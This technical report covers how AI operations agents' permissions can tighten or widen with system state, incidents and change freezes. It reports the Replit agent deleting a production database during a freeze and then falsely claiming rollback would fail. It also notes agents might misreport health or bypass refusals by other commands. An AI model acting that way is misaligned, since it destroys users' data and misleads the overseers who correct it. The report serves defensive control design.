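With one threshold, the agent loses the permission twice and regains it twice in 14 minutes. It could start a rollout at 14:32 and have it cut off a minute later. Hysteresis avoids this but keeps the agent from deploying until 14:57, 23 minutes after the single threshold would have let it resume. If the shop needs a corrected release in that time, an engineer has to deploy it.

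With hysteresis, the state also has to include history. At a failure rate of 3%, the policy permits a deployment if the rate is rising from 0.3% but forbids it if the rate is falling from 33%. The decision point therefore needs a record of whether the restriction is already in force and how long the rate has been low. Shajari specifies that this record must come from protected storage and never from the agent, which could falsely report that the rate had been low for ten minutes. Shajari also suggests that permissions may reasonably shrink faster than they recover, and insists that when policy requires a response to a confirmed, critical integrity failure, hysteresis must not delay it.

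### Deriving permissions from evidence

Somebody at the shop decided that deploying at 86% load was too risky and wrote that into the policy. G. Shajari's system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), published in November 2026, instead derives the agent's permissions from the reasons for trusting it.

Suppose the operations agent earned permission to deploy by completing 200 trial deployments, all at loads below 80%. At 86% load those results are still genuine, but they no longer cover the conditions the agent faces. Shajari therefore applies two separate tests to each piece of evidence. It is valid if it is still sound as a record, for instance because it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable if present conditions match the ones it assumed. Evidence has to pass both tests before it can support a claim about the agent, and a policy then converts the supported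 claims into permissions:

usable(*t*) = evidence that is valid at *t* and applicable to the state at *t*

claims(*t*) = the claims that usable(*t*) supports

Eff(*t*) = F(C(agent), state at *t*, usable(*t*), claims(*t*), policy), with Eff(*t*) ⪯ C(agent)

The procedure F calculates the permissions. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect", so the ceiling limits the result as it does in the simple intersection.

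Shajari's example is an agent that trades shares. In the sample policy, an evaluation labelled E-17 supports the claims that the agent's model and trading strategy are sound. E-17 assumes that the agent still runs the same version of the model, that market conditions are normal or only somewhat elevated, and that market data are no more than 30 seconds old. If any of these assumptions fails, E-17 no longer supports those claims. A broader claim, that autonomous trading is safe, depends on nine smaller claims and fails if any one of them does. When the broader claim fails, the sample policy caps orders at $1,000, requires human approval and lets the agent only propose trades.

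The policy can also set permissions directly from conditions. If the exchange halts trading, the agent loses permission to place orders, no matter what the evidence shows about its competence. Every row of the shop's table is a rule of this kind.

Because the evidence concerns one agent and one version of its model, two agents with the same ceiling can have different permissions in the same market. G then depends on the agent as well as on the systems around it. Besides listing actions, the result sets spending limits, how independently the agent may act, which approvals it needs, and whether it trades with real money ("live") or simulated money ("paper"). Zhang and Zhang require evidence for a change that tightens one part and loosens another, such as lowering the order limit while dropping an approval, just as they do for an increase. Shajari acknowledges their work as the closest precedent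 for the ceiling, but says the chain from evidence through claims to permissions is new.

### The trading prototype

Shajari built a prototype into AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, with a simulated broker receiving the orders. The ceiling allowed orders of up to $30,000.

The first experiment tested default deny, the rule that any consequential action missing from the ceiling is forbidden. An order for Nvidia shares reached the broker. The gateway refused an options trade because the ceiling covered only shares, and refused an action called "trade structured derivative" because nobody had authorized it. It stopped both before any later check. Default deny doesn't depend on live state, but it means a newly discovered tool starts with no permissions.

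In another experiment, Shajari replaced the agent's model. The evidence about the old model no longer applied, and the agent's permissions shrank. The paper does not give the new limits.

In the experiment most relevant to state-conditioned permission, only the market changed. The model, prompt, tools, credentials and ceiling stayed the same, and the evidence remained valid. In the normal market, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a condition that the evaluation had not covered, the policy cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose paper orders, which someone else had to approve and release. The policy restored the original permissions when the market returned to normal.

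The experiment directly set the value that marked the market as unusual, so the prototype didn't have to detect this itself. Detecting that current conditions differ from everything tested so far may be the hardest part of the job, and it remains untested.

Shajari then applied two policies to the same facts. Under both, the claim that autonomous trading was safe lost its support. The cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one set a $5,000 limit and let the agent keep trading live without supervision. Shajari says this flexibility is intended, since people accept different levels of risk. It also means that missing evidence does not by itself change the agent's permissions, so the protection depends on whoever writes the policy.

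As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, and the permissions didn't change. This was an easy case, because nothing in the policy depended on the theme. A system that reacts only to declared dependencies will also ignore a change that matters if nobody declared the dependency, and Shajari says the experiments don't show that the declared list is complete.

The calculation is quick. Recalculating permissions after a relevant change took 3.6 microseconds, and processing an irrelevant change took 1.0. Checking a request against the domain's rules took 0.47 microseconds, and comparing the version numbers that let the gateway refuse out-of-date approvals took 0.08. These are averages over three runs of 100,000 repetitions, which Shajari timed on a preliminary version for security operations, not on the trading path. They exclude networks, storage and the gathering of evidence.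 The shop's readings may be up to 60 seconds old, so the age of its data matters far more than the calculation time.

Shajari alone designed the model, built the prototype and wrote the tests, and has two pending patent applications in the area. The 48 tests of the trading version check that the mechanism works as Shajari intended. Shajari acknowledges this, and also that the mechanism has not been compared with a well-built alternative, such as a system that re-evaluates handwritten rules whenever something changes.

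A handwritten rule such as "in an unusual market, cap orders at $1,000" would have had the same effect in the market experiment and been much simpler. The replaced model is a better argument for Shajari's approach, because a table of system states like the shop's would not reflect the change. Even then, a simpler rule could suspend an agent's permissions whenever its model version changes. Tracking evidence is probably worthwhile only when an organization has too many agents and tests for its staff to remember which permission depends on which test.

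### The environment and the session

Several other recent designs also change an agent's permissions as it runs, but most respond to the state of the session rather than the state of the environment. Session state is the record of the agent's current task: what the user asked for, what the agent has done and which data it has read. Environment state is the condition of the systems the agent acts on, such as the checkout's failure rate. Restarting the agent with a new task would clear the session record but would not fix a failing checkout.

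The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which only the session matters. A user authorizes a single purchase, and the agent delegates it to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. Both permissions are genuine, but together they allow two purchases. The survey's remedy is for the system to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step before buying it, so that the two agents can't both claim the last one. The shop's telemetry would not reveal this problem, just as a record of purchases would not reveal an outage.

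Three designs show how runtime controls treat the two kinds of state. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for supervising agents, developed at Barclays. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a security system must do before it allows an agent's action. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announces the March 2026 general release of the third design, a commercial gateway.

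| Design | What it uses about the agent and session | What it uses about the environment | The 14:25 deployment by a well-behaved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shajari | Test evidence, model version, behaviour, approvals | Any condition the policy declares | Refused, if the policy covers checkout failures |
| Wang and colleagues | Goals, past actions, delegation, risk tier | Market conditions, in one example | Probably permitted |
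| Errico | Original request, past actions, data read, tool outputs | No required input | Probably permitted |
| AWS | Caller, tool inputs, safety scores, session history | The time of day | Permitted, unless the shop supplies the failure rate |

#### MI9

Wang and colleagues first score an agent's level of agency. They rate the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, and divide the total by 36 to get an index. If the shop's operations agent scored 8, 5 and 6 on the three groups, its index would be 19/36, or about 0.53, which would put it in the third of four risk tiers. Agents in higher tiers get closer monitoring and harsher treatment for the same violation.

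While the agent works, MI9 watches for changed goals, forbidden sequences of actions and departures from normal behaviour. One rule might require a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. When something goes wrong, MI9 can respond at four levels:

1. It monitors the agent more closely and adds human checkpoints.
2. It lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans.
3. It withdraws some tools or makes them read-only.
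4. It moves the agent to an isolated environment where tools return realistic but harmless responses.

These levels would suit state-conditioned permission well, since an outage rarely justifies shutting an agent off completely. But Wang and colleagues deliberately base their sequence rules on the agent's behaviour instead of infrastructure signals. The environment appears mainly in an example for an investment bank, which sets limits for a trading agent during "market hours, normal volatility" but none for abnormal volatility, when they would matter most.

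In 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. It blocked only 57.8% of attempts, though the other two blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. The blocking rate matters more for a system that controls permissions. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results, so MI9's performance on a working system is still unknown.

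#### AARM

Errico addresses individually harmless actions that are harmful in combination. An agent may have permission to read customer records and send email, but if it emails an outside address right after reading the records, it could be leaking them. The policy therefore evaluates each action together with everything accumulated in the session, and returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask a person, or defer.

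Deferring an action would be useful to the shop. In Errico's example, an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, which may or may not be legitimate. The system suspends the action and keeps track of it until more information is available. The shop could similarly defer a deployment during an incident, as long as it checked the conditions again before letting the deployment proceed.

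The decision point needs to get its readings of the shop's condition directly, not from AARM's session record. That record includes tool outputs, so it could contain the shop's condition, but only as of the agent's last telemetry check. If the agent last checked at 14:05, then at 14:25 the record would still show a healthy checkout. The agent would also be choosing when its own permissions were updated.

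Other designs rely on the session too. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) takes into account permission modes, the origin of tools, the user's consent and the session's state. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses approvals that expire after a set time or number of uses, and traces where data came from before letting it leave. It issued denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, so session-based controls, too, can interfere with legitimate work.

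#### Cedar and agent gateways

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing authorization rules, and promotes it as readable by people and open to analysis by automated reasoning. Each rule permits or forbids a caller (the principal) to perform an action on a resource, sometimes subject to conditions. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user called John process refunds. The stated limit is $500 or less, but the rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A policy with many thresholds has many places where this kind of mistake can occur.

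AWS's gateway intercepts an agent's calls to its tools and checks each one against the rules. A call succeeds only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, as AWS explains. This produces the intersection without any extra work: the permit rules define C, and the forbid rules remove whatever is missing from G. In plain Cedar, the shop could write its deployment policy like this:

```
permit (
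  principal == Agent::"operations",
  action in [Action::"readTelemetry", Action::"restart",
             Action::"rollBack", Action::"deploy",
             Action::"deleteData"],
  resource
);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { context.incident || context.checkoutRestricted };
```

It is hard to supply the two values at the end. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows that the framework passes Cedar the user's identity, the tool's name, its arguments and some details of the call, none of which describes the condition of the shop. The policy schema documentation for AWS's gateway lists the tool's input parameters as the only context a rule can read, although AWS's example policies also use the time, safety scores and session history.

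HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a gateway interceptor, a small program that runs before the Cedar check and can add information to the request. The shop's interceptor could look up the incident status and the checkout's condition. If the rules can read only the tool's inputs, the interceptor would have to put the values in those inputs, and it should overwrite anything the agent has already written in the same fields so that the agent can't declare the checkout healthy itself.

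Hysteresis needs one more component, a separate service that tracks the checkout failure rate, applies the 5% and 2% thresholds, and gives the interceptor a single yes or no for "checkoutRestricted". Plain Cedar can't express rules about earlier events. AWS released a compatible language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). But that history covers the agent's session, while the shop's rule depends on ten minutes of checkout failures, most of them unrelated to the agent's calls.

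## Restricting agents during peak load, incidents and change freezes

The shop is an invented example, but engineers already run systems that refuse requests when load is high, too few servers are healthy or there have been too many recent failures. They built most of these systems to keep services running, and the systems restrict people and ordinary programs as well as AI agents. An organization that reuses them for its agents also inherits their known faults.

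### Peak load

When a service receives more requests than it can handle, it has to refuse some of them, which engineers call load shedding. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, explains how Google chooses which requests to refuse. Each request between Google's internal services carries one of four labels.

| Label | What happens if the request fails | Default for |
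|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Serious effects that users notice | Nothing, reserved for the most critical requests |
| CRITICAL | Effects that users notice, possibly less severe | Production jobs |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Little harm, since the caller can retry minutes or hours later | Batch jobs |
| SHEDDABLE | Little harm, even if failures are frequent | Nothing |

The signal is the server's utilization, usually the share of its reserved processor time in use. Each label has its own threshold, so as load rises the server refuses SHEDDABLE requests first and CRITICAL_PLUS requests last. Google smooths one of its load readings so that a brief spike doesn't trigger refusals, for much the same reason the shop uses hysteresis. If a request causes further requests to other services, those inherit its label.

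The shop could label the operations agent's rollbacks CRITICAL and its searches through last month's logs SHEDDABLE_PLUS. At 86% load, a search might then fail while a rollback goes through. The agent shouldn't choose the labels itself, because it could always pick the highest. Google sets labels as close as possible to the user's browser or phone and overrides them only in specific places. The shop's enforcement point could assign them based on the action.

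Refusing a request also takes work, and an overloaded server can spend most of its processor time on refusals. Google therefore makes the calling program, or client, hold back some requests before they reach the network. Each client counts two things over the past two minutes: *requests*, the number its application attempted, and *accepts*, the number the server accepted. It then rejects each new request with probability

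*P* = max(0, (requests − *K* × accepts) / (requests + 1))

The constant *K* sets how many refusals the client tolerates before it holds back. Google generally uses 2. If a client has attempted 1,000 requests and the server has accepted 400, then

*P* = (1,000 − 2 × 400) / 1,001 ≈ 0.20,

so the client drops about one new request in five. With *K* = 1.1 it would drop about 56%. The lower value spares the server, but clients then take longer to notice that the server has recovered, because fewer of their requests get through to test it.

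Google warns that this method may not work well for clients that send requests only occasionally. An agent that deploys code is one such client. If it has made no requests in the past two minutes, the formula gives (0 − 0) / 1 = 0, and its deployment goes ahead however busy the server is. Throttling suits an agent's frequent calls, such as telemetry queries, but for rare and risky actions the decision point has to read the load directly.

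Agents may also respond to a refusal by trying again. Google allows three attempts per request, which in the worst case nearly triples the traffic to an overloaded service. A second limit stops a client from retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests, which keeps traffic to about 1.1 times its original level. When retries are likely to fail, a server can return an "overloaded; don't retry" error, and an agent's tools could pass that reason on to the model.

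### Removing servers

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, runs each copy of an application in a unit called a pod. Administrators and their tools often need to remove pods, for example to restart the machine they run on. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes the pod disruption budget, which protects an application from losing too many copies at once by letting its owner specify how many must stay available.

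To remove a pod, a program sends a request to the eviction interface. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists three codes that the interface can return. Code 200 means the removal can proceed. Code 429 usually means the removal would break the budget, and the caller may try again later. Code 500 means there is a misconfiguration, such as two budgets for one pod.

Suppose the shop runs its 30 checkout servers as pods and requires 27 to stay available. When all 30 are healthy, the operations agent can evict three, but must wait for a replacement to start before evicting a fourth. If hardware failures have already taken out two, the agent can evict only one, because accidental losses also count against the budget. The check depends on the number of healthy pods, not the caller's rank, so the same limit applies to the shop's most senior engineer.

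But the budget constrains only callers that use the eviction interface. Someone who deletes a pod directly, or deletes the deployment that manages it, bypasses the budget. Updates that replace pods gradually aren't limited by it either and have their own settings. The shop therefore has to leave direct deletion out of the agent's permission ceiling. Otherwise, after getting a 429, the agent could find another command that removes the pod.

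The budget can also block a repair. When an administrator empties a machine, Kubernetes by default waits for an application's unhealthy pods to recover before removing them, so pods that never recover stay on the machine. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a setting that always allows unhealthy pods to be evicted. For other stuck evictions, it suggests pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly.

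Ordinary automation has handled these refusals badly. The bug report *4.1.4 cluster creating 400+ eviction requests a second* (Choudhary, 2019) describes a controller that kept sending requests at that rate even though all of them failed. A state-conditioned permission for an agent needs a limit on retries as well as a rule for refusing.

### Error budgets and change calendars

Load and the number of healthy copies describe a service's current state, while an error budget is based on its record over several weeks. The team sets a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the error budget is the remainder, here 0.1%. Over 28 days, that allows about 40 minutes of complete failure. Google's *Embracing Risk* counts failed requests instead of minutes, because the company's services are usually still working somewhere in the world. A service with a million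 requests in that period can have 1,000 failures.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team to halt all changes and releases if a service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, until the service is back within its SLO. The only exceptions are security fixes and P0 issues, which are bugs urgent enough for everyone to drop other work. Thurgood's reason for restricting changes is that they cause roughly 70% of outages.

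The error budget would not have stopped the shop's 14:25 deployment. About 0.3% of checkouts fail even on a quiet day, so a 99.9% target would be out of reach, and we can suppose the shop chose 99.5%. With a million checkout attempts in 28 days, that target allows 5,000 failures, of which ordinary failures use up 3,000. The shop handles about 1,500 attempts an hour, so an outage that affects a third of them adds about 500 failures an hour and would take about four hours to use up the remaining 2,000. Five minutes into the outage, almost all of those are left, so the budget allows the deployment. An error budget is useful in the weeks after an incident, when the service has recovered but is known to break too easily.

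It is also slow to restore permissions. In a scenario from Google Cloud (2018), a service fails half its requests for an hour and nobody can find the cause. After the first week, the team pauses feature releases until the outage drops out of the 30-day measurement window. Google Cloud warns that if developers keep building features throughout a freeze, unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Coding agents would probably increase this backlog, so an organization that freezes their deployments may also need to limit how much code they write.

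Thurgood wrote the policy for people, who can take disputes about it to the chief technology officer. Applying it to an agent requires the decision point to read the remaining budget and refuse deployments when there is none. Someone other than the agent also has to decide which changes qualify as P0, for the same reason that the agent shouldn't label its own requests.

A change calendar is simpler, because the only signal is the date and time. Staff mark certain periods as closed, such as the week of a big sale, and the deployment tool blocks changes during them. Staff can also keep the calendar closed by default and open it for a few hours of maintenance each week. An agent can't reopen the calendar by changing the checkout's error rate, so the signal is harder to influence than most. But the calendar still allows deployments if the checkout fails during an open period, so the shop also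 needs the incident rule.

### The Replit code freeze

A freeze that the deployment tool enforces is very different from one that someone only describes to an agent. In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a company's production database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was testing the agent and posting about the experience.

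According to Lemkin's account in Fortune (2025), the agent ran destructive commands during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to production. The commands wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced text saying that it had panicked in response to empty queries and had violated explicit instructions. It also generated a false claim that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

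The agent's statements about panicking are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates other text. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* identifies three safeguards that were missing in this case. The freeze was stated only in words, which the model could ignore. A single credential gave access to both the development database, where the agent was supposed to work, and the production database. Nobody saw the exact database change before it ran.

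With an instructed freeze, the words "make no changes" are part of the text the model reads, along with error messages, earlier requests and other task details. The freeze holds only if the model follows them every time. With an enforced freeze, the agent can still request a change, but the decision point checks for a freeze and denies the request. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* makes the same distinction, treating prompts such as "do not perform change operations" as a way to prevent mistakes and relying on access policies for security.

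Replit's response included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. Planning-only mode is the closest of these to an enforced freeze. But separating the databases would have prevented this deletion even without a freeze, because an agent working on development could not have reached production data. As with the Kiro outage, the first lesson is to lower the permission ceiling. An enforced freeze matters more for an agent like the shop's, which has good reason to change production on most days.

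### When a repair agent needs more power

The main objection to restricting permissions during an incident is that a repair agent needs them most then. If the shop blocks deployments at 14:20 and the only fix is a corrected release, the rule prolongs the outage.

AWS designed its DevOps Agent, which investigates failures in customers' cloud systems, so that its permissions can expand during incidents rather than contract. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes elevated permissions for changes that an operator approves "during operational events".

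Break-glass access is an older way to widen permissions. In an emergency, someone can take a permission they normally lack, but they have to justify it later. The UT Austin lecture suggests either break-glass access or approval by two people for irreversible or destructive actions, such as deleting data. It says break-glass access should have stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

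The review protects less well when an agent uses break-glass access. An engineer who uses it without good reason has to explain why to colleagues, and knowing this discourages abuse. It is unclear whether the prospect of a review would restrain an agent in the same way, so a person should approve its emergency access in advance. The lecture adds that a system should never treat an operator's unavailability as permission.

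When criticality-aware access control detects a critical event, it automatically grants extra permissions to whoever can respond, then withdraws them when the event ends or a time limit expires. This is quicker than waking an engineer, but anyone who can cause the event can also obtain the permissions. For example, an agent whose faulty release broke the checkout would receive extra permissions.

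*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for financial institutions that sets an agent's permissions when a workflow starts. Later components can receive narrower permissions but never broader ones. An agent that needed emergency powers would therefore have to start a new workflow under a new grant. This takes time, but it prevents an agent from gaining power halfway through a task. The paper doesn't claim that the design has been validated in production.

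During an incident at the shop, actions that are easy to undo and likely to reduce the damage are good candidates for wider permission. The shop should make it harder for the agent to take actions that are difficult to undo, or that add another possible cause of the problem while staff are still looking for the original one.

| Action | Change during an incident | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Wider, with access to detailed logs from more services | The agent needs them for diagnosis, though they may expose customer data |
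| Roll back | Available without approval | It returns the checkout to a version that worked |
| Switch to the backup data centre | Available with an engineer's approval | Staff can switch back, but a mistake affects every customer |
| Restart servers | Available, a few at a time | Restarting too many at once would deepen the outage |
| Deploy a new feature | Forbidden | It can wait, and it could cause a second failure |
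| Deploy a corrected release | Available with an engineer's approval | It may be the only cure, as in Thurgood's exception for P0 issues |
| Delete data | Forbidden | The loss may be permanent and may destroy evidence of the cause |

This version adds two approved actions to the shop's earlier incident rule. If no engineer answers, the agent can still roll back a recent release, which should be enough if that release caused the failure.

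### Keeping a repair only if health does not worsen

The rules so far check the system's condition before an action. For repairs, checking afterwards may be more useful, because nobody can be sure in advance that a repair will work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud systems without human help and undo any attempt that makes matters worse.

STRATUS has separate agents for detecting failures, diagnosing them, repairing them and undoing repairs. The first two can only read. To decide whether a repair helped, the system calculates the severity of a state *s*:

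μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then goes through the following steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent in the group may change anything.
3. It measures severity again.
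4. If severity is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while servers are out of service, then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade is kept. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. After each completed or undone repair, severity can never exceed its level when the agents first detected the failure.

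This guarantee requires every action to be reversible, so STRATUS rejects an action that it can't undo or replaces it with one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially where an action affects other organizations, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The shop's agent could undo a change to a server setting, but it couldn't take back an email to customers.

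The STRATUS paper tests its system on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and removes parts of the system to see which ones matter. These are the AIOpsLab results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| System | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
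| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 (46.2%) | 223 seconds | $0.21 |

Retrying without undoing failed repairs solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. With undo, retries solved seven more. A current model would probably get more repairs right the first time and gain less from retrying, but the rule would still limit the damage from the repairs it got wrong.

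On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. This result is weaker than it looks because in eight problems the simulated fault disappeared when the affected pod restarted, so STRATUS could succeed by restarting pods one after another. Chen and colleagues note that this approach may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting.

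The guarantee also covers less than customers might want. Customers are affected throughout the repair, including when severity reaches 30, even if the undo agent later brings it back to 15. Total severity can also fall while the shop breaks more of its service agreements. Suppose the shop gives each broken agreement a weight of 3 and every other problem a weight of 1. Six alerts, two broken agreements and three unhealthy machines give a severity of 15. A repair that clears five alerts but breaks a third agreement lowers severity to 13, so the undo agent leaves the repair in place.

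Even so, the rule answers much of the objection about repair agents, because it lets an agent try several risky repairs during an incident if each is reversible and the agent has sole control while it works. The shop would have to stop engineers and other agents from making changes meanwhile, since STRATUS coordinates only its own agents.

### Permissions in current cloud operations agents

Few operations agents can change the systems they work on. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison showing that it improved results in production. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026)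 found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations.

AWS's DevOps Agent gained the ability to make changes in August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes several limits that apply together. The customer gives the agent a role that sets its maximum permissions. An operator must approve each operation, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent can use only the actions on AWS's supported list. It will not delete resources such as databases and storage, even if the role allows it and the operator approves.

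Takayama tested it on two staged failures. In the first, somebody had removed a firewall rule that a database needed. The agent found the problem and proposed restoring the rule, but couldn't do so because the action wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The first case shows that a fixed list can block the right repair in the middle of an outage.

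Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent gives customers more choice, with two levels of access and a separate run mode, according to *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. At the Reader level, the agent can diagnose problems but has to request temporary permission before it acts. At the Privileged level, it has standing permission to make changes. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for an administrator's approval, while in Autonomous mode it acts by itself. Microsoft says that with enough access, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool.

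Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then set a trigger to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals. A trigger is the kind of event that starts the agent, so the agent's independence depends partly on what has gone wrong. But those few weeks may not include a severe outage, and a routine alert can be the first sign of one. *Run Modes*, a page on a demonstration site for the product, recommends Review mode for production incidents.

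Neither product's main controls check whether the customer's service is healthy before permitting a change. AWS says its policy is for operational events, but the policy contains no condition that checks for one. The operator who approves each change has to judge whether it is a good time to make it. To automate part of that judgement, the shop would have to add its own check between the agent's request and the operator's approval.

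## When conditions change after an action is approved

A check made before an operator approves a change shows the shop's state only at the time of the check, and the change may run minutes later. Suppose the shop's deployment service runs one rollout at a time and is partway through the checkout release, updating one server a minute, when the operations agent asks to deploy a new version of the basket.

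| Time | The shop | The basket deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | 0.3% of checkouts fail | The decision point permits it, and it joins the queue with the label "approved" |
| 14:20 | A third of checkouts fail, and staff declare an incident | It waits, although the policy now forbids deployments |
| 14:21 | The system stops the checkout rollout | It moves to the front of the queue |
| 14:22 | The incident continues | The deployment service sees the label and starts the rollout |

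The decision point's decision was correct at 14:10, but nobody requested a new one before the basket deployment ran. Stopping the faulty checkout rollout made that deployment start sooner. It ran on a stale authorization, an approval still in use after the conditions that justified it had changed. Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Usage control's ongoing checks stopped the checkout rollout, but they don't cover actions still waiting in the queue unless somebody applies them there too.

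### How many actions get through

Suppose the agent is instead deleting discontinued products from the catalogue, five a second, when the incident begins. Monitoring takes 30 seconds to detect the problem, and the alert takes another 10 seconds to reach the enforcement points. The agent's tokens last 15 minutes.

If the authorization server checks the shop's condition only when it issues a token, the worst case is a token issued just before detection. The agent can use it for another 900 seconds, so the number of deletions after the change is up to

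5 × (30 + 900) = 4,650.

If the enforcement point checks the condition at every action, deletions continue only until the news arrives:

5 × (30 + 10) = 200.

In general, an agent that makes *r* writes a second can make *r*(*d* + *L*) writes in the first case and *r*(*d* + *p*) in the second, where *d* is the detection time, *L* the token lifetime and *p* the propagation time. The first formula assumes that the authorization server is notified as soon as monitoring detects the incident. If the notification also took 10 seconds, the total would be 4,700. Both formulas give the worst case. On average, a token is halfway through its life when monitoring detects the problem, so the average in the first case is about 2,400 deletions.

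Of the 200 deletions that remain, 150 happen before anything has detected the incident, so no change to authorization can prevent them. Once the shop checks every action, faster monitoring is the better investment.

### The DynamoDB outage

A stale check caused a major failure at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025, in automation that involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for which servers should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place.

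1. One Enactor made this check, started applying its plan, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
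5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and every network address behind DynamoDB's main address disappeared.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to the database in that region. The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a correct plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services had trouble until the following afternoon. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

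The Enactors already wrote their changes in transactions, operations that either happen completely or not at all. But they compared the two plans' ages earlier, outside the transaction. If each transaction had included that comparison, it would have rejected the old plan however long the delay.

### Outdated approvals in AI agents

AI agents routinely leave gaps of this kind, because the model reads something in one tool call, decides what to do, and acts in a later call. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the problem in agents built on language models. Lilienthal and Hong took tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office environments, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of these, an early call reads something that a later call relies on being unchanged.

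Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers, and 14% in the plans the agent actually made.
- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

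With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three tasks out of 66. The gap shrank by 95%, which is a clearer gain, but fusing the calls doesn't help when a deployment waits 12 minutes in a queue.

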